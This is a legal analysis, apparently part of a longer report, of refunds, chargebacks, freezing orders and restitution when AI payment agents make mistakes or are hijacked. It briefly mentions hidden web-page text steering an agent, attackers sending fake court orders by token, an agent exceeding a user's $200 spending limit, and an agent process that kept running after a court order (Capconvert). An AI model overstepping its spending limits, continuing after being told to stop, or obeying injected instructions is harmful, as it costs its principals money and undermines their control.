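Existing remedies assume that someone outside the customer's control caused the problem. Rules on unauthorised payments cover theft of the card, rules on undelivered or misdescribed goods cover sellers who break their promises, and error rules cover banks that send the wrong amount. None of these fits a mistake made by the customer's agent, because there was no thief, the bank and the seller did as asked, and everyone else treated the agent's instructions as the customer's own.

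One US statute comes closer: section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the model law mentioned earlier, which 49 states have enacted. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood read it as letting customers reverse a transaction if the shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error, even if the provider's terms say otherwise. The section's wording is narrower than their summary. It covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with another party's automated system, so it fits a user who types 100 mugs instead of one better than an agent that misreads a correct order. The user must also report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The section undoes the purchase but doesn't require the bank to refund the payment.

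### The UK and the European Union

Under UK and EU law, a refund depends first on whether the customer consented to the payment. If they didn't, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer has up to 13 months to report the payment, and may have to bear the first £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, or more if they were grossly negligent. The bank has to prove that the payment was authenticated, and a record that someone used the customer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove consent. However, the bank's contract sets out how the customer gives consent. If it treats an agent's confirmation as the customer's own, the customer is in roughly the same position as an American customer.

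The same legislation includes a little-used right that is well suited to payments made by agents. A payer can get a refund of an *authorised* payment made through the seller, such as a card payment, if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the payment was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The bank can consider the payer's past spending, the contract and the circumstances. The payer has eight weeks to request the refund. The usual examples are hotel and car-hire bills, where the customer agrees to pay before anyone knows the total.

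Whether this covers the $1,000 chair depends on which act counts as the authorisation. The right applies if it is the user's original instruction, which set a limit but no exact amount, because $1,000 is far above what the user could have expected. The right does not apply if it is the agent's confirmation at the checkout, which specified exactly $1,000. The answer isn't obvious because lawmakers wrote the rule before anyone had to draw this distinction.

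Under English law, a bank must make inquiries before paying if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an agent's instruction is an attempt to defraud the customer, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). The court had human agents in mind, such as a company director emptying the company's account. A customer might argue that the same duty applies to a hijacked AI agent whose payments look plainly wrong, but would have to show that the bank had grounds for suspicion at the time.

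In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money themselves. The UK protects victims of this fraud more than most countries do. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to reimburse them up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. They can deduct an excess of up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made the fraud harder to resist. The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities.

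The scheme does not cover agent mistakes. If a customer pays a legitimate seller and is unhappy with the result, that is a private dispute, even if the purchase was odd. It is less clear whether the scheme covers fraud aimed at an agent, because it is meant for consumers whom a fraudster has deceived, and a fake invoice that deceives only the agent may never reach a human. Charging the receiving bank half would still make sense in such cases, since it gives that bank a reason to look for mule accounts whether the fraudster deceived a person or an agent.

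Under rules that took effect in October 2024, UK banks can also delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. They need reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and they have to use the time to make inquiries. The delay keeps all the money in the payer's account, whereas most stolen money that reaches a mule account leaves it within a day, as the Lloyds figures showed. But a bank can't delay a payment just because the purchase is foolish, and an unusual payment by an agent with no established payment pattern may not look suspicious enough.

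The EU has moved partway in the same direction. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a recipient's name matches the account number before sending a transfer. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new payment regulation that would make banks reimburse customers deceived by someone impersonating the bank. A name check can stop a payment when an agent has the wrong account number, but not when it orders the wrong item from the right seller.

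### Brazil's Pix

Pix, run by Brazil's central bank, shows that an instant payment system can have a built-in clawback. A defrauded payer can report the fraud through their bank up to 80 days after the payment. The payer's bank notifies the recipient's bank through a shared central system, and the recipient's bank blocks whatever money is still in the account. The two banks then have seven days to examine the complaint. If they agree that there was fraud, the blocked money goes back to the payer. If the account held too little, the recipient's bank can keep returning money as it comes in, up to 90 days after the payment.

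The recipient's consent isn't needed, which is the main difference from a recall on most instant payment systems. A receiving bank can also hold a suspicious payment to an individual for up to 72 hours without waiting for a complaint.

The original design reached only the first account to receive the money. Criminals empty that account within minutes, so victims recovered less than a tenth of the money they claimed. A new version, mandatory for banks since February 2026, traces the money through later accounts and lets the banks holding it block it. A button in banking apps now lets victims start a complaint without a phone call. Both changes shorten the slow stages described in the previous section.

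The mechanism covers fraud and operational failures by banks. Buyers can't use it for disputes with a seller or for payments they sent by mistake, so the user in Brazil with the $1,000 chair would need the seller to agree to a refund. Payments by a hijacked agent fit the mechanism better because a fraudster receives the money.

### What signed mandates prove

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes for shopping agents, called Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay respectively. Both use card tokens tied to the agent and are meant to keep the user's instructions with the payment. Visa has since issued rules that, according to Goodwin, require a company that lets users place orders through agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user permitted, and keep detailed records. Following these rules protects the company from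 the network's fines, but users can still sue it for going beyond what they allowed.

Google's AP2 protocol produces similar evidence in the form of signed mandates. If the user's mandate sets a limit of $200 and the checkout record shows $1,000, the user can quickly prove that the agent broke its instructions. Without the mandate, the user would have to reconstruct an old chat, and the provider might well hold the only complete copy.

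But most disappointing purchases won't break a numerical limit. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with an hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The ticket meets every condition the user stated and is almost useless. The mandate helps the airline and the card issuer in this case, because it shows that the user signed for any flight within those limits and doesn't record the user's unspoken assumption that the connection would be feasible.

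Mandates therefore help users who set precise limits and hurt those who sign broad mandates. Many people will sign them, because specifying every detail takes about as long as doing the shopping themselves. Goodwin says providers face the same difficulty, because asking users to review a seller's terms before each purchase would reduce disputes but make the product less attractive.

The signature is also limited as evidence of consent because it can show that the user's device approved the mandate, but not why the agent chose a particular seller. If hidden text on a web page steered the agent towards a bad purchase within the user's limits, the mandate, the checkout record and the receipt would all be in order. An investigator would need the agent's own logs, which normally belong to the provider. Signed records help sellers and issuers most, since they only have to show that they received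 a valid instruction. A user who claims that something went wrong inside the agent has to get evidence from the company that built it.

### Who should bear the loss

Several large US banks have answered this in their terms. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a section of the agreement under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank says it doesn't monitor agents, even when someone has manipulated the information they act on. Customers must revoke an agent's access themselves and keep evidence that they did so.

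This extends a rule that already applied to people. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for everything done by a person they have authorised, including transactions that the customer "did not want or intend". It also sends most disputes to private arbitration and rules out class actions. If other banks' terms are similar, courts may take a long time to settle how Regulation E applies to agents.

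Other banks have gone further and restricted agents' access to accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in or make transactions, though customers can share read-only data with some providers. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for their payments, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it would also block agents. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that banks are warning customers that they are responsible if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked.

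The banks have a reasonable point, since they didn't choose the software and can't see the instructions the customer gave it. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks said in September that shopping agents could expose card details and were outpacing consumer protections. Albu notes that the same banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products paying more interest. Banks that rely on cheap deposits therefore have a commercial reason to keep agents out, in addition to their concerns about fraud.

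Wells Fargo's terms are subject to consumer protection law, and no US bank can use a contract to take away a right that Regulation E gives a consumer. When an agent simply makes a mistake on a personal account, the new terms mostly restate what the regulation probably already provides. They matter more when an agent is hijacked, because the law there is unclear and a customer who reads the terms may give up without complaining. Business customers have less legal protection because Regulation E doesn't cover them.

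PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are looking into whether lenders are unfairly trying to make customers liable, and PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) identifies California as one state examining the question. Both articles date from December 2026, and neither reports a decision. By contrast, Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

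A third view is that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A New York enforcement attorney argued this at a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which reports the remark, also describes a difficulty for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

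For the $1,000 chair, charging the provider seems right. The provider knew about the $200 limit and could have enforced it with a line of ordinary code, while the seller and the bank did not know about it. Providers can also spread the cost over all their users, and providers whose agents make more mistakes would pay more. The argument is weaker for the flight connection, where a better instruction would have avoided the problem and people can disagree about whether the agent did badly. It fails if the user runs a freely available model on their own computer, because the user is then also the provider.

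Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* lists American Express as the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. American Express offers this protection voluntarily, and if it costs the company little, competitors may copy it well before any regulator requires them to.

### False disputes

The main objection to making reversals easier is that people will abuse them. A buyer who regrets a purchase can blame the agent, and the agent can't convincingly contradict them. Goodwin expects "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute", with customers claiming they never accepted goods they simply don't like. The issuer has to investigate, but the seller usually loses the money, and a seller with too many chargebacks can lose the ability to take cards.

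False disputes are expensive for sellers. Suppose a shop makes $100 profit on a $1,000 chair. If a buyer keeps the chair and wins a false dispute, the shop loses the $900 it paid for the chair and perhaps a $20 fee. It needs the profit from more than nine other sales to recover the loss.

Fraudsters have already abused payment reversals on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A fraudster sends money to a stranger, says it was a mistake and asks the stranger to send it back as a new payment. The fraudster then reports the original payment as fraud and, if the claim succeeds, gets the same money back a second time.

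These are good reasons to avoid a general right to refuse anything an agent buys, but they are much weaker objections to refunds when an agent breaks a recorded limit. A buyer can't invent a $200 cap after the purchase if the mandate signed beforehand doesn't include one, and a buyer who did set a cap has an honest claim if the agent ignored it. Requiring the buyer to return the goods removes most of the profit from a false claim. A small excess like the UK's £100 would discourage casual false claims, but it would also rule out nearly every claim over the tiny payments that agents often make.

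Digital purchases remain a problem because a buyer can copy a dataset, return it, and keep using the copy. Sellers of data and software will probably resist refunds more strongly than sellers of physical goods, and agents buy from them most often.

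## Court orders that freeze assets

When a bank or card network won't return a payment, a court can stop the recipient from spending the money before trial. The main tool in England is the freezing order. It improves the chance that a respondent who loses will still have assets to pay the judgment, but it doesn't transfer anything to the claimant or put the claimant ahead of other creditors.

### How an English freezing order works

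The High Court can grant an injunction whenever it considers this "just and convenient". Claimants usually apply without notifying the respondent. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that a warning could prompt the respondent to move the assets. The claimant gives evidence in an affidavit, a sworn written statement. Since April 2025, claimants have also had to use an official model order.

According to 2TG's *A Practical Guide to Freezing Orders* (2025), written by barristers, the claimant must show:

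- a serious issue to be tried, which judges still often call a good arguable case;
- assets that the respondent owns or controls;
- a real risk that the respondent will dissipate them, leaving a judgment unpaid;
- that an order would be just and convenient.

A claim can be a good arguable case without having a better than even chance of winning. Dissipation means disposing of assets without a good reason, so a respondent who is only paying bills isn't dissipating assets.

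Because the judge hears only one side, the claimant must disclose facts and arguments the absent respondent would have raised (the duty of full and frank disclosure). The claimant also gives an undertaking in damages, a promise to compensate the respondent if the order causes a loss and the court later decides the claimant should pay.

The order covers assets up to a stated value and makes the respondent disclose what they own. The respondent can still spend money on living expenses and lawyers, and usually on ordinary business. The court reconsiders the order at a hearing called the return date, which the respondent can attend. This hearing is usually 7 or 14 days after the order, according to notes in the Ministry of Justice's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025). A respondent who disobeys is in contempt of court and risks a fine, seizure of assets or up to two years in prison.

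### Proprietary injunctions

A freezing order supports a claim for money, whereas a proprietary injunction protects specific assets that the claimant says belong to them. A claimant seeking a proprietary injunction doesn't have to prove a risk of dissipation, and the respondent normally can't use the disputed assets for living expenses if they have other money.

Suppose a thief takes bitcoin worth £100,000 and also has £60,000 in savings. A proprietary injunction protects all the bitcoin, even if its price doubles, but not the savings. A freezing order for £100,000 covers both, but lets the thief pay rent. If the bitcoin falls to £30,000, most of what the claimant can hope to recover is in the savings. Claimants therefore often ask for both orders, and LexisNexis' *Proprietary asset preservation injunctions* notes that there is a model order combining them.

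The choice between a freezing order and a proprietary injunction can depend on the kind of token. In *Smithers and Usanova v Persons Unknown*, victims of a fake trading platform lost about £10.5 million. Cadbury's *Served on the blockchain* reports that the judge ordered the return of traced bitcoin because each unit on the Bitcoin ledger stays identifiable until someone spends it. The judge treated ether and the stablecoin USDC as losing their identity once transferred, and awarded money instead. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, so on this reasoning a claimant trying to recover them may need a freezing order rather than a proprietary injunction.

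### Who has to obey

Both orders bind the respondent, not the asset. Anyone else who knows about the order and helps the respondent break it can also be in contempt. If a court freezes the contents of a Bitcoin address, whoever has the private key can still sign a transfer, and the network will still process it.

For this reason, claimants' lawyers send copies to banks and exchanges as soon as they can. A bank with a copy normally blocks the account to protect itself, and it can ask the court for directions if it is unsure which assets the order covers. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope for claims against foreign third parties* reports that anyone, even someone abroad, who knowingly helps to break an English freezing order may have to pay damages. The claimant in that case had spent about ten years trying to collect two judgments from the same man, so the threat of damages doesn't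 guarantee payment.

An English court also needs a recognised legal ground, called a gateway, to bring someone abroad into a case. In *Gilbert v Broadoak* (2026), the claimants already had a judgment for about £4.2 million against a finance company when they obtained a worldwide freeze against a woman in Spain and a Spanish company that appeared to have received the finance company's money. *Jurisdictional Gateways and Freezing Orders* (Tonnard, 2026) explains that the judge lifted the freeze because none of four possible gateways applied. One of them required a live dispute with the finance company, and the judgment had ended that dispute. An appeal on another gateway was due in July 2026. Unless the appeal changed the law, someone who wants to freeze a principal's money in the hands of a foreign associate should act before winning the main case.

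### Wilden v Person Unknown

On 1 December 2025, a man calling himself Brian Smith cold-called Stephen Wilden, the managing director of a German engineering company. Smith offered to recover bitcoin that Wilden had lost when a trading platform closed. He persuaded Wilden to buy more bitcoin and send it to new wallets, which Smith controlled, supposedly to meet technical and regulatory requirements. Over the next eight weeks, Wilden sent about 32.46 bitcoin, worth nearly €2.6 million, in 49 transactions.

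| Date | What happened | Days after Wilden was locked out |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2026 | Wilden's password stops working and Smith stops replying | 0 |
| 15 March | Investigators finish a tracing report | 48 |
| 17 March | A judge grants orders without notice | 50 |
| 14 May | Return date | 108 |
| 5 June | Judgment continues the freeze until trial | 130 |

The investigators traced all the bitcoin to HTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The thieves had pooled it with other funds, so the investigators calculated Wilden's share. Freshfields' *Tracing cryptoassets in the English High Court* (2026) says the application succeeded largely because of the investigators' report, which listed the address, amount and date of each transfer.

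On 17 March, Mrs Justice Obi granted a combined proprietary and worldwide freezing order against the unknown thief. She also ordered Huobi Global, the Panamanian company believed to own HTX, to disclose information about the account. Such disclosure orders are called Bankers Trust orders, after a 1980 case. They require a bank or exchange to reveal what happened to property that someone else probably stole, and the claimant doesn't have to show that the bank or exchange did anything wrong.

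*Stephen Wilden v Person Unknown* (Vassall-Adams, 2026) sets out the conditions. The claimant needs good grounds for saying the assets were theirs and a real prospect that the information will help find or preserve them. The request must be no wider than necessary, and the claimant's interest must outweigh the harm to the exchange and its customer's privacy. The claimant also promises to pay the exchange's costs, compensate it for any loss, and use the information only for tracing. Wilden had little left to back these promises, but the judge accepted them because the fraud had taken his life savings.

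HTX didn't comply. It sent formulaic emails suggesting that Wilden contact the police, and nobody represented it at the hearing. Vassall-Adams accused it of "providing a safe haven for the proceeds of crime", continued the freeze, and made Smith and Huobi liable for Wilden's costs of £60,993.91. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the UK government sanctioned Huobi shortly afterwards. By the date of the judgment, Wilden still didn't know the thief's name and had no sign that HTX had frozen the coins.

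The court made the orders two days after the date on the tracing report, so it caused little of the first 50 days of delay. Two days is still far longer than Global Ledger's estimate of 10 to 15 minutes for stopping stolen funds at an exchange. A faster order might not have helped Wilden, since HTX ignored the one he got.

Legal costs also make this remedy unsuitable for most payments by agents. Wilden's bill before any trial was more than 200,000 times the average x402 payment on Base. Someone who lost a few hundred dollars would have to join with other victims or rely on the police.

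### Smithers and police freezes

*Smithers v Persons Unknown*, decided in March 2026, concerned a different fraud from *Smithers and Usanova*. Criminals used malware called Inferno Drainer to empty the wallets of people who connected them to fake cryptocurrency sites. Enyo Law's *Recent guidance from the High Court on establishing jurisdiction in crypto-fraud claims* (2026) dates the original freeze to mid-February, about a month before the return date.

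The claimants couldn't show that the frozen accounts held their coins. They argued instead that the account holders had taken part in a conspiracy and owed damages for it (Bushell, 2026, *Commercial Court Finds Good Arguable Case That, Where Cryptoassets Were Taken From*). They could then get a freezing order without tracing every token, but they needed convincing evidence that each account holder was involved. DLA Piper's *Freezing Cryptoassets* (2026) notes that the judge relied heavily on an expert's explanation of how the fraud worked.

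Because the assets were online, the court also had to decide whether the case belonged in England. The judge found a good arguable case that a resident of England and Wales suffers the damage there, and saw little use in debating the technical location of tokens. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has provisionally proposed looking instead at where the claimant was when they lost the asset. For claims that concern property in England, it would look at who has practical control of the asset and where they are. Under the *Smithers* approach, it doesn't matter if an English principal's agent was running on a server in Oregon. A test based on practical control is harder to apply if the only copy of the key is on that server.

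The judge questioned how useful an order against unknown people would be when the exchanges were overseas. The claimants planned to win a quick judgment and then enforce it in the countries where the exchanges were based. Meanwhile, their solicitors were considering asking courts there to recognise the freeze.

Police in the UK have a separate power to freeze wallets held with cryptocurrency companies connected to the UK. They apply to a magistrates' court and need reasonable grounds to suspect that the assets came from crime or that someone intends to use them for crime. Victims can then ask for their assets back without bringing a civil claim against the thief.

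*Victims and Crypto Wallet Freezing Orders*, by the law firm Edmonds Marshall McMahon, describes the second such return to a victim, in September 2025. The victim had lost 10 million tether, a dollar stablecoin. A tracing firm flagged several wallets, and the Metropolitan Police froze one at the exchange Kraken. It contained 87 ether, all from the theft, then worth less than $450,000, or under 5% of the loss. The police power is much cheaper for victims than a civil case, but victims can't make the police use it, and the law firm complains that reports to the national fraud line get little response.

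### Freezes in US federal courts

US federal courts have limited power to freeze assets before judgment. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), investors sued a Mexican toll-road company over unpaid notes and feared that it would give its remaining assets to other creditors. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a federal court could not freeze assets to protect an ordinary claim for money. The majority reasoned that federal courts have only the equitable powers that English courts had in 1789, and that English courts didn't begin issuing modern freezing orders until 1975. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that technology had made it much easier to move assets out of reach.

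Despite *Grupo Mexicano*, federal courts can still use state procedures for seizing or tying up property before judgment, where state law lets claimants do so. The ruling also doesn't prevent a freeze when the claimant seeks an equitable remedy over particular assets, such as a constructive trust, in which a court treats whoever has the property as holding it for its rightful owner.

Bruce Cohn used this second route after a woman he met on a dating site persuaded him to put more than $2.4 million into a fake trading platform. An investigator traced the money to six blockchain addresses holding USDC. Truncale (2025), in *Bruce Cohn v. Anna Popescu*, held that the court could freeze the assets because Cohn sought a constructive trust over specific stolen assets that he could trace. The judge granted a 14-day restraining order on 23 May 2025, extended it, and then on 20 June replaced it with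 an injunction lasting until trial.

The freeze worked because Circle, which issues USDC, blocked the six addresses after the first order. The thieves didn't have to cooperate, and the claimant didn't need to know who they were. The thieves had also left the money there during the case, which Cohn couldn't have counted on.

The outcome is less clear if an issuer refuses. A federal injunction binds outsiders who know about it and act together with the defendant, and an issuer could argue that merely letting a transfer happen isn't acting together with the defendant. The claimant in *Newton AC/DC Fund L.P. v. Hector DAO* tried to avoid this problem by asking Kirsch to order Circle itself to block a wallet's tokens, although Circle was not a defendant.

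In August 2026, the exchange Bybit (2026) announced that it had sued North Korea, its military intelligence agency and the Lazarus hacking group over the theft of $1.5 billion in February 2025. It also obtained a preliminary injunction freezing stolen assets. North Korea is very unlikely to obey a US judge, so in practice the order is aimed at the exchanges and issuers that still hold some of the money. Most of the money had probably moved many times in the almost 18 months between the theft and the announcement.

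The effect of these rules depends on whom the principal sues. A principal who accidentally sends tokens to a stranger can ask for a constructive trust over those tokens. But if the principal seeks ordinary damages from an AI company for supplying a careless agent, *Grupo Mexicano* generally prevents a federal court from freezing the company's bank account before judgment.

### Serving an order by blockchain token

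A claimant has to notify the respondent of a case, which is difficult when the claimant knows only the respondent's blockchain address. Courts have therefore let claimants send that address a token containing a link to the documents. An English court first allowed this in 2022, in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*. According to the National Law Review, the judge thought it would make the unknown respondents more likely to learn about the case.

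Claimants can serve legal documents on unknown wallet owners by sending tokens to their wallets. In *Osbourne v Persons Unknown*, published by The National Archives, tokens reached three wallets within ten minutes. On Bitcoin, a claimant can instead attach a short message to a transaction. Galaxy, a cryptocurrency firm, verified that a claimant in New York used this method to serve the unknown owners of 39,069 addresses in 98 batches over two days in May 2026.

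Sending a token to a wallet doesn't freeze the assets in it. A Singapore court allowed investigators to attach permanent tokens to wallets linked to a hack. Newsio reports that these tokens warn exchanges and other traders but don't block transactions. Tokens are mainly useful for giving notice, because a court can proceed without a respondent who has had fair notice. In *Smithers and Usanova*, the court gave judgment against people who had received tokens or messages and never replied. The claimants couldn't serve three of the addresses and didn't seek judgment against their owners.

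Service by token is even less likely to reach anyone if an agent manages the wallet. Most wallets receive many spam tokens, and an agent may not open them or tell its principal about them. Training agents to follow instructions in unexpected tokens would be a bad solution because attackers could send fake court orders. It would be safer for the agent to forward anything that looks like a legal document to a person, who can check it with the court.

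### Who to name when an agent controls the money

As of December 2026, no published decision appears to have frozen assets run by an AI agent. One may exist under seal, since courts often keep these orders secret at first, as the judge in *Cohn* did. The rules above still apply to people and companies whatever tools they use, so the claimant mostly has to work out which person or company can stop the agent.

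An AI agent can't be the respondent to a freezing order because it isn't a legal person. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, expect US courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct.

| Possible respondent | What they may be able to do | When naming them achieves little |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Cancel the agent's access and disclose the assets | The claimant can't find them, or only the software has the key |
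| Operator running the agent as a service | Switch off the agent or stop its payments | The operator is abroad and ignores the court |
| Developer | Disable the agent remotely, if they kept that ability | Users run their own copies of the code |
| Wallet host | Block transfers and identify the customer | The wallet is self-custodied |
| Persons unknown | Possibly anything, once the claimant finds them | Nobody responds and no company holds the assets |

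The principal is the obvious respondent for a freezing order because they normally own the assets. A wallet host usually hasn't done anything wrong, so the claimant would send it a copy of the order and seek a disclosure order if necessary. Terms that disclaim responsibility for an agent wouldn't prevent this. *AI Agents Can Move Money* quotes the terms of Coinbase's AgentKit, which lets developers give agents wallets, as stating that an agent's actions "are not acts of Coinbase". That disclaimer may help Coinbase defend a claim for damages, but a court can order a company to disclose information even if it isn't at fault.

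Including the developer in a court order makes sense only if they can still affect what the agent does. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes a case in which the developer could. In March 2026, a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction to stop the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from accessing customers' Amazon accounts, even though the customers had given permission. The injunction restricted access to a website and didn't freeze any money.

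If the claimant doesn't know who is behind an agent, they can sue "persons unknown", but Jennifer Craven of Pinsent Masons stresses that the description must define a clear group of people. "Whoever controls the private key to this address, or the software that uses it" would be better than "the agent's owner", which might fit several people. The law firm CMS warns that a court may also refuse to let a claimant serve unknown people until the claimant has made reasonable efforts to identify them, such as seeking information from an exchange. These methods all work only if there is somebody to find, and there may be nobody behind an ownerless agent.

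A court can freeze assets after a software mistake, even if no hacker was involved. MGR Online (2026) reports that in March 2026, Singapore's international commercial court barred a customer from dealing with 780 bitcoin and 816,773 USDC after a platform's accounting system failed to record earlier withdrawals. The platform had credited the customer with far too much cryptocurrency. PR Newswire adds that the judges found it arguable that the customer knew about the mistake. The owner of an agent like Lobstar Wilde could make a similar argument against a recipient who realised that a huge tip was an error, if the recipient could be identified before selling the tokens.

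### If the agent keeps paying

The closest decision on an agent that keeps operating after a court order is *Capconvert v. Brown*, a California trade-secrets case. Capconvert, a marketing agency, accused a former employee, Benjamin Brown, of using its confidential information to build a competing business. The court temporarily barred Brown and his company from using that information or any AI agents developed with it. The court then issued a preliminary injunction in May, according to *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026).

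Brown said he had told his agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but a background process kept using the data. In July, a magistrate judge found that Brown had violated the temporary order. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge rejected his attempt to distinguish his actions from the agent's. The judge also saw no evidence that Brown, who admitted having no technical expertise, had asked an expert to check whether his instructions would work.

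The *Capconvert* order expressly mentioned AI agents, unlike ordinary freezing orders. But the English model order says an individual must not break it personally, through other people "or in any other way", which seems wide enough to cover software. A principal who knows about the order and leaves an agent running would have little excuse. One who took sensible precautions that failed should at least face a lighter punishment. Claimants normally have to serve an order personally before asking a court to punish someone for breaking it. The lack of personal service became an issue in *Klotho Brands v Stanford* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025).

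To comply with a freezing order, a principal should take away the agent's ability to pay, because telling it to stop may not work. For a card or bank account, the principal cancels the agent's token or login. For a self-custodied wallet, the principal has to stop the program, its scheduled jobs and any other agents it has started, and cancel permissions that let smart contracts withdraw tokens. The principal should then check the account or ledger to confirm that payments have stopped, and keep the agent's logs.

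Moving the money to a safer wallet may break the order, so the principal should first get the claimant's written agreement or the court's permission. The principal should also check that they have a copy of the private key before deleting anything. If the only copy is on the agent's server, wiping the server would destroy access to the assets the court wants to preserve.

A freezing order may not require the principal to stop every payment. Suppose an order freezes assets up to £50,000 and the principal has £80,000. They can normally spend £30,000 as they like. But if two agents each have a separate £30,000 limit and each spends £20,000, the principal has £40,000 left and has broken the order. Someone has to enforce one limit across all the agents, and leave a margin if some of the assets are cryptocurrencies, whose prices could fall.

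### Wrongful freezes

Freezing the wrong wallet can harm people uninvolved in the dispute. In Hong Kong, a man traced stolen cryptocurrency to several wallets at the exchange Binance, including one that pooled many customers' funds. Binance froze the individual accounts he identified but told him why it would not freeze the pooled wallet. He then obtained an injunction over that wallet without showing the judge this correspondence. According to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong Court discharges proprietary injunction against cryptocurrency exchange Binance* (2025), the court lifted the injunction in October 2025 because he had failed to give full and frank disclosure and had no good reason to apply without notice.

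Errors in tracing can do more lasting damage. CMS reports that the claimant in *Jones v Persons Unknown* won a judgment and the return of assets on the basis of flawed expert evidence. Tonnard reports that the *Smithers* court continued its orders despite a risk that the tracing method would catch innocent people's assets. However, Tonnard's dates for the case conflict with Enyo Law's, so Tonnard may be describing a different hearing.

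The undertaking in damages is meant to deal with these mistakes, but it is worth little if the claimant has no money, as in *Wilden*. In *Cohn*, the judge didn't require the claimant to put up any security. Both decisions are understandable, because otherwise a thief could escape a freeze by taking everything the victim owned. But they mean an innocent business could lose weeks of income with no realistic chance of compensation.

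A claimant whose agent made the disputed payment also can't tell the judge it was theft while leaving out logs that suggest the agent misunderstood an instruction. Whether the payment resulted from theft or a misunderstanding affects both the strength of the claim and the risk that the recipient will hide the money.

### Faster and automated orders

Newsio quoted Jonathan Benton, founder of the firm behind the Singapore tokens, as saying that the process "can happen in hours if needed". English judges also hear urgent applications outside normal hours. But a faster hearing would have saved Wilden very little time, because tracing the money and preparing the case took up almost all the time before his order.

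Binance addressed that problem better in the Hong Kong case by offering to freeze the identified accounts for seven days, so that the claimant could get a court order or the police could make a request. A short hold on specific accounts gives the victim time to collect evidence and does limited harm if the complaint is wrong. Such holds depend on the exchange's willingness to help, so lawmakers would have to make them compulsory to reach companies like HTX.

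Courts could also issue orders in a form that software can read. A wallet host's system could check the court's digital signature and block the listed accounts within seconds, even at night. The signature would make forged orders harder to use, but if a genuine order listed the wrong address, the system would block that account just as quickly. Hosts would need an equally fast way to receive corrections.

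Automating the judge's decision would be much harder. Software can easily tell that an agent spent $1,000 when its signed limit was $200, but if the money went to an established seller who delivered the goods, there is usually no reason to freeze it, because the seller is unlikely to hide it. When a thief might disappear with the money, someone has to decide whether the tracing is reliable and whether the account holder has an innocent explanation. A program could prepare the evidence on both questions for a judge and impose a brief hold on the account that expires if no judge confirms the freeze by a fixed deadline.

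## Recovering money from whoever received it

A freezing order keeps assets in place, but the claimant still needs a legal ground for getting them back. The simplest is restitution for a mistaken payment, which can require a recipient to repay money even if they did nothing wrong. If the recipient earned the money under a contract, the claimant may first have to rescind the contract, which means cancelling it and returning what each side received. Tracing lets a claimant pursue whatever the recipient exchanged the property for. Avoidance lets creditors recover certain transfers made by someone who can't pay their debts.

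Two defences limit these claims. Good-faith purchase protects someone who paid for property without knowing, or having reason to suspect, that another person had a claim to it. Change of position protects someone who honestly spent or lost the money because they thought it was theirs, and who would be worse off if they had to repay it all.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Whose state of mind matters |
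|---|---|---|
| Restitution | A mistake caused the payment, and no valid contract entitles the recipient to keep it | The payer's |
| Rescission | A false statement led to the contract, or one side exploited the other's serious mistake | Both sides' |
| Tracing | A continuous link between the lost property and what the defendant now holds | The defendant's, if they claim to have bought in good faith |
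| Avoidance | The payer tried to defeat creditors, or was insolvent and gave value away or favoured one creditor | The payer's under some rules, nobody's under others |

When one program pays another, there may have been nobody thinking about the payment, which makes it hard to say who was mistaken.

### Mistaken payments

English law requires a claimant to show that the recipient gained at the claimant's expense and that there is a recognised reason to reverse the gain. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the High Court of England and Wales accepted the payer's mistake and a lack of authorisation as reasons, and either could apply to a payment by an AI agent. The payer's carelessness doesn't usually defeat the claim. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), the court held that an insurer could recover money it had paid after its directors forgot that a policy had lapsed.

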